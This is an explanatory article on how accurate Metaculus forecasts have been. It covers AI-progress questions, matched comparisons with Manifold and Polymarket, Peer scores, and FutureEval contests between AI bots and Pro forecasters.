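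Two years later, Javier Prieto found a more complicated pattern in a study published by the grantmaking organisation Open Philanthropy (2023). Open Philanthropy had commissioned 111 questions on AI progress from Metaculus in 2019 for a prize tournament, and 69 had resolved unambiguously by June 2023. Prieto scored the Metaculus Prediction as it stood when each question closed.

Forecasts on the 69 AI questions had an average log score of 0.701, against 2.17 for all resolved continuous questions on the site. A flat forecast scores 0, and each additional point means at least twice the density on the true answer. About 70% of the forecasts beat the flat one, which is not as bad as it sounds, because even a perfect forecast for the sum of two dice would beat a flat one only two times in three. The comparison with 2.17 is also a little unfair, since almost half of the AI questions closed more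 than a year before they resolved, which is unusual on Metaculus.

To test whether forecasters expected too much or too little progress, Prieto checked how much probability each forecast had placed below the true answer, reversing the scale where lower numbers meant faster progress. If forecasts are unbiased, these percentages should spread evenly between 0% and 100%. They did across all 69 questions, but only because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI systems, and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. They also slightly overestimated economic measures such as technology companies' share prices, but that could have been chance.

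One question asked for the best score in January 2022 on COCO, a test of how well software detects objects in images. The median forecast was 58.9 and the answer was 63.3. Prieto suspected that on some benchmark questions, forecasters drifted towards the current record when months passed without a new result, and then a new paper broke it after the question closed. The largest overestimate was of how much performance a dollar would buy in the best graphics card. The median forecast was about three times too high, which Prieto blamed on a price spike from supply shortages and cryptocurrency mining. The spike was a one-off, so this miss is weak evidence of any lasting bias in forecasts about computing power.

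Open Philanthropy's study raises doubts about whether these results show that AI does surprisingly well on tests while its effects on the world lag behind. Many of the supercomputers in the computing questions mostly run scientific simulations, and the number of papers in a six-month period may depend on conference deadlines. Most of the questions also resolved before or very soon after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

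Other research gives some support to the benchmark finding. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment from 2021 to 2023 in which both AI experts and forecasters with outstanding records underestimated progress on benchmarks. The AI experts had improved by the second year, but the forecasters still guessed too low.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analysed a survey of 421 people, run outside Metaculus. The median forecast was nearly exact on two of five benchmarks, too high on one and too low on two. Respondents expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annualized revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. This underestimate is the reverse of what Prieto's economic questions suggested, so it would be unwise to correct today's Metaculus forecasts using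 the biases of 2021 or 2023.

### No AI score since 2023

No one appears to have published an accuracy score for questions in Metaculus's AI category that resolved from 2024 to 2026. The figures above cover a few dozen binary questions, nearly all from before the current generation of AI systems.

The closest available results don't score AI questions separately. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports a Brier score of 0.084 for the Community Prediction on 568 binary questions that resolved between 2019 and 2025. It sorts questions into broad topics, including technology, but has no separate group for AI. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* covers a 2026 tournament that included AI questions, but it breaks the results down by question type, not by topic. Metaculus often shares data with researchers, so someone could calculate a score for AI questions without waiting for more to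 resolve.

### Long-range questions

A newer score would still be little help in judging the forecasts that attract the most attention. In a 2026 snapshot, Metaculus showed a median date of September 2027 for the first "weakly general" AI system and November 2030 for the first general one, each based on roughly 1,800 or 1,900 forecasters. The displayed range for general AI was March 2028 to October 2036. Both questions were still open, so neither had a score.

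Prieto's study found no decline in accuracy as the time between a question's close and its resolution grew, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a large one. The 95% interval for the effect ran from −0.002 to +0.002 points per day. At the lower end, scores would drop by 0.73 points over a year, which is more than the average score of 0.701. The longest gap among the resolved questions was about two years.

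Metaculus's AI categories include questions on company funding, legislation, export bans and the popularity of research fields, so someone could forecast all of these well and still be wrong about general AI. Metaculus acknowledged that a good record across its AI questions doesn't guarantee accuracy on any particular one. It argued that forecasting general AI, except in the very long term, requires knowledge of underlying factors such as access to hardware, but that this knowledge may not be enough.

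Forecasts can be tested for rational updating before a question resolves. If a forecaster updates rationally, the squared changes in their probability should on average add up to the fall in uncertainty, measured by p(1 − p). A forecaster whose probability swings back and forth without becoming more certain is overreacting to news. Grilo applied this test to the second half of each question's life so far, including questions that were still open, and could not reject rational updating for the AI category. But a crowd that never changed its forecast would also pass, no matter how wrong it was.

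When the general AI question resolves, it will add one result to the record. Many related questions, such as whether humans will be extinct five years after general AI arrives, can't resolve until years after that. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* calls extending track-record methods to long-range questions an open problem. It recommends frequent tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away. These would at least show which kinds of forecaster have been right about AI so far.

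## Comparisons with Manifold, other platforms and AI forecasters

In 2024 a critic of Manifold, a play-money prediction market, compared it with Metaculus using each site's self-reported Brier scores, where lower is better. Metaculus had a score of 0.111 and Manifold 0.168. The scores come from different questions, as the critic acknowledged, so they don't show which site forecasts better.

Manifold lets users post questions on almost anything, including a daily coin flip. The best possible forecast for a coin flip is 50%, which always scores 0.25. If a site with 1,000 resolved questions and an average score of 0.111 added 695 coin flips and forecast 50% on each, its average would rise to 0.168, though its forecasters would be as good as before. A 5% forecast that a 20-sided die will land on 20 has an expected score of 0.0475, so a site with 1,000 questions and an average of 0.168 could lower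 it to 0.111 by adding about 900 such rolls. The self-reported averages may also use different evaluation times.

### A matched test on 64 questions

A fair comparison needs the same questions over the same period. In 2023, a Metaculus employee analysed 64 resolved binary questions that a Manifold account called MetaculusBot had copied from Metaculus. For each question, the employee kept only the period when it was open on both sites, then calculated the time-averaged Brier scores of the Community Prediction on Metaculus and the market price on Manifold.

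Metaculus's average score was 0.084 and Manifold's was 0.107, and Metaculus did better on 48 of the 64 questions. Log scores gave the same ranking. The gap of 0.023 is less than half the gap between the platforms' self-reported scores, so the choice of questions may explain much of the self-reported gap.

A paired t-test, which compares the two sites question by question, gave a p-value of 0.0001. The employee also resampled the set 100,000 times, drawing 64 questions at random with repeats allowed, and Metaculus had the better average every time.

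These tests treat the questions as independent, but many were about the war in Ukraine. If the 64 questions held only as much information as 16 independent ones, Metaculus's record would amount to 12 wins out of 16. A fair coin would do at least that well about 4% of the time, so the record would still favour Metaculus but would be much weaker evidence.

The questions were also not a random sample, because the person running MetaculusBot picked them by personal preference, emphasizing Ukraine and Metaculus's category for effective altruism, a movement concerned with doing the most good. All the questions came from Metaculus, so they suited its users' interests. Questions copied from Manifold to Metaculus might have given a different result.

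Metaculus also had far more forecasters per question. Some of the Manifold markets probably attracted fewer than ten trades. In a market with little money, one small bet can move the price a lot, and the price stays wrong until someone notices. Manifold's prices showed brief spikes, and some markets went stale. Manifold has since improved its liquidity, so the study may understate its current accuracy. The employee saw no clear sign that Manifold did better on its busier questions, and guessed that Metaculus would keep a lead even with equal numbers of forecasters.

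The study can't settle whether markets are worse than polls of forecasters, because that depends largely on the reason for the gap. The reason hardly matters to someone deciding which site to consult. The gap may not last, because a Manifold trader could profit by programming a bot to bet towards the Community Prediction.

### Other matched comparisons

The critic of Manifold reported that in the 2023 contest run by the blog Astral Codex Ten, which put the same questions to everyone, Manifold did worse than both Metaculus and a simple average of the same number of entrants.

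A project on Manifund, a site for funding small projects, extended the matched method to Polymarket, where people bet real money. The team found 43 questions with matching resolution criteria and compared each pair of sites over the period when both had the question open. At its last update, the team was still finding errors in the data and had no results to report. Its Polymarket data included only the prices of completed trades. When a market has little trading, the last trade may be old, so the midpoint between current offers to buy and sell would be a better measure of the market's forecast.

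### How Peer scores adjust for difficulty

Metaculus has the same problem within its own site, because forecasters choose which questions to answer and some choose easier ones. The Peer score deals with this by comparing each forecast only with other forecasts on the same question. If P is the probability a forecaster gave to the outcome, then on a binary question:

Peer score = 100 × (ln P − average of ln P for all other forecasters)

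Suppose three people gave probabilities of 80%, 60% and 40% to what happened. Their Peer scores are +49, +6 and −55. These add up to zero because each difference between two people counts for one and against the other. If the question were harder and they had given half those probabilities, 40%, 30% and 20%, each log score would be 0.69 lower but the Peer scores would be the same. If they all said 50% on a coin flip, they would all get zero.

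Metaculus also calculates a Peer score for the Community Prediction. The score is usually positive, which Metaculus attributes to the combined forecast being less noisy than most individual forecasts and updating more often. In its analysis of a tournament from the second quarter of 2025, Metaculus reported an average Peer score of 12.9 and said the Community Prediction had ranked in the top ten of the site's leaderboard over every two-year period since 2016. In its spring 2026 analysis, Metaculus put the average at 14.8.

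On a binary question, a Peer score of 12.9 means giving the actual outcome about 14% more probability than other forecasters typically did, such as 68% instead of 60%. The top-ten rank is good evidence that the crowd beats nearly all its members. A few individuals may have beaten the crowd in any given period, some of them probably by luck.

The Peer score can't show whether Metaculus is more accurate than Manifold, because it compares forecasters only with others on Metaculus. It also depends on how accurate those others are, so a forecast that scores 12.9 against ordinary users would score lower against experts.

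### FutureEval and its human baselines

Metaculus's FutureEval programme uses a similar method to compare AI models with people. It runs all major models on most of Metaculus's open questions, giving each the same simple prompt and usually a summary of recent news. To rank the models, it compares their log scores in pairs and converts the results into a "skill score", with OpenAI's GPT-4o set at zero. If model A beats GPT-4o by 10 points and model B beats model A by 5, model B has a skill score of about 15, even if it never answered the same questions as GPT-4o. Only forecasts from a model's first year count, because accuracy tends to fall as its training data gets older.

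Metaculus has two human baselines, the Community Prediction and one from Pro Forecasters, whom it selects for their strong records. It calculates both from questions that both humans and bots have forecast, going back to the first forecast by its first AI model. This avoids the main flaw in comparing self-reported Brier scores. The baselines are running averages, so new results can change them. Pros answer only about 100 questions per tournament, so the two baselines probably rest on largely different questions, which makes the gap between them less certain.

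In a June 17, 2026 copy of the leaderboard on Metaculus' *Measuring the forecasting accuracy of AI*, two scores, 36.00 and 22.38, are higher than any AI model's. The 36.00 belongs to the Pros, since Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* put them at 36 in July. The 22.38 almost certainly belongs to the Community Prediction, the only other human baseline. The best AI model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 19.54, followed by Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 18.04.

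The best model on that list was therefore about 3 points behind the crowd and 16 behind the Pros. A 3-point lead would correspond to giving an outcome about 62% when the model gave it 60%, and a 16-point lead to giving it about 71%. Astral Codex Ten put the rate of improvement at 0.9 points per month. At that rate, a model released three or four months after Claude Opus 4.5 would match the crowd, so the June ranking may already be out of date.

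### Contests between Pros and bots

The leaderboard tests models with a standard prompt. FutureEval also holds tournaments in which outside developers enter bots with their own research tools, prompts and combinations of models. After each tournament, Metaculus compares a team of the ten best bots with a team of ten Pros.

In spring 2026 the teams answered the same 99 questions. Metaculus picked the bot team using a separate set of questions, so a bot couldn't get onto the team through luck on the 99. For binary questions it took the median forecast of each team, and for a question that resolved Yes it calculated:

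Bot team's score = 100 × ln(bot team's probability / Pro team's probability)

A score of zero means the teams did equally well. The bot team averaged −1.25, which on a binary question means giving the actual outcome about 1% less probability than the Pros did. According to Metaculus, the Pros did better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins.

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on December 1, reported that the bot team averaged −0.26 in the summer contest. The two-sided p-value was 0.935, which implies a 95% interval of roughly −7 to +6.

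| Contest | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −7 to 6 |

The bots improved greatly between mid-2025 and spring 2026, but the change from then to summer could easily be due to chance. The 2024 contests had only binary questions, so the bots' worse scores in early 2025 may partly reflect the addition of multiple choice and numerical questions, which were harder for them at the time.

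The conditions were close to equal. In spring the Pros had three days for each question and could read each other's forecasts and comments. The bots had only the last hour and a half and couldn't see the Pros' forecasts. Metaculus scored both teams when the question closed, so neither gained much from later news.

The 16-point gap on the leaderboard is consistent with the tiny gaps in the 2026 contests, because the leaderboard figure is for a single model with a simple prompt, while the contest figures are for a team of ten customised bots. In spring, the top bot alone scored −4.51 against the Pro team. Adding weaker bots doesn't help. Wilson reported that a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 in summer.

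These contests did not include the Community Prediction. If the Pros are about 14 points better than the crowd, as the leaderboard suggests, a bot team that matches the Pros should also be well ahead of the crowd. That inference combines results from different questions, so a direct test would be better.

### Papers that claim to beat the crowd

Several researchers have compared their own AI systems with the Metaculus crowd. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, tested 12 models on 464 Metaculus questions from the second half of 2024. On the main set of 334 questions, the best model, OpenAI's o3, had a Brier score of 0.135. Lu compared this with a human crowd's score of 0.149 and concluded that frontier models had surpassed the crowd.

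But the 0.149 came from an earlier paper by Halawi and colleagues, who used different questions from a different period. Lu also cited a crowd score of 0.121 from a third set of questions, and comparing o3 with that score would reverse the conclusion. Lu warned that scores from different question sets are not directly comparable, so we can't tell from the paper whether o3 beat the Metaculus crowd.

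In the paper's comparison with experts, Lu reported that a group hired by Metaculus scored 0.0225, far better than o3's 0.135, but the experts' figure is a median across 157 questions and o3's is an average. A median ignores the size of the worst misses, which usually contribute most to an average Brier score. The experts' average was 0.157, slightly worse than o3's, although they answered only some of the questions. On a smaller set, which they also answered only in part, the experts had the better average, 0.122 against 0.138 for o3. Neither difference is large enough to rule out chance.

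Lu took more care over leaked answers. All the questions concerned events after the models' training data ended, but for the main set Lu collected news articles after the fact and filtered them by publication date. An article updated after publication could still have contained the outcome. For the other 130 questions, Lu collected the news on the day each question opened. The score for o3 barely changed, from 0.135 to 0.138, so leaks probably had little effect on the main result.

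Leaks are a bigger concern in Phan and colleagues' 2024 test of a system called 539. The test used 177 Metaculus questions that had already resolved, and the system searched for old news through Google, whose dates for articles are sometimes wrong, so it may have seen information from after the forecast date. The system scored 0.0999 and the crowd 0.0952. A statistical correction to the system's probabilities improved its score to 0.0934, narrowly ahead of the crowd, but the researchers didn't apply the same correction to the crowd's forecasts. When Halawi ran the system on a different set of questions, it scored 0.195 and the crowd 0.141.

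FutureEval avoids this kind of leak because nobody knows the answers when the bots make their forecasts.

### Have AI forecasters already overtaken people?

Alexander wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (November 2026) that AI forecasters "now equal or beat top human performance" on traditional forecasting questions. The claim was mainly about specialised systems built by forecasting companies. Alexander estimated that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude were about six months behind.

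Some evidence comes from the Metaculus Cup, an open tournament with about 50 questions per season. In spring 2026, people took the top two places and a bot from the company Preseen came third. By August 20, bots held five of the top ten places in the summer Cup, including first. De Neufville (2026), who works with Preseen, cautioned in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that these results were more like those of exhibitions than of strict head-to-head contests. With so few questions, luck strongly affects the rankings. Entrants can also get decent scores by copying the Community Prediction once Metaculus reveals it.

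ForecastBench is a benchmark that compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. In July 2026 its organisers reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. But the organisers had last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical extrapolation that becomes less reliable over time.

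Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the claim of parity. Good Judgment, which provides superforecasters' predictions to clients, found that AI models had not matched its forecasters in client work, though it admitted that the sample was small. It also objected that an AI system anchored to market prices will move whenever the market does, even when the market overreacts. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the question, but the objection matters for any test in which the AI can see a market price or the Community Prediction, because the AI can then match the crowd without adding any information. Good Judgment also cited Metaculus's statement that its Pros had led "by a large margin", which was true of the contests up to mid-2025 but not of the two in 2026.

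On current evidence, the best AI systems are about as accurate as the best human forecasters on short-term questions. The Metaculus contests don't show that they are better, since the Pros have never lost one. The researchers Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, because chance limits how accurate anyone can be and people are already near that limit. If they are right, the bots' scores should level off around zero. Scores in two contests were near zero, which is consistent with this prediction but also with the bots being about to overtake the Pros.

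Alexander makes an exception for questions about AI itself, where both people and AI systems have repeatedly underestimated progress. In summer 2026, top forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics that year, and it did so in September.
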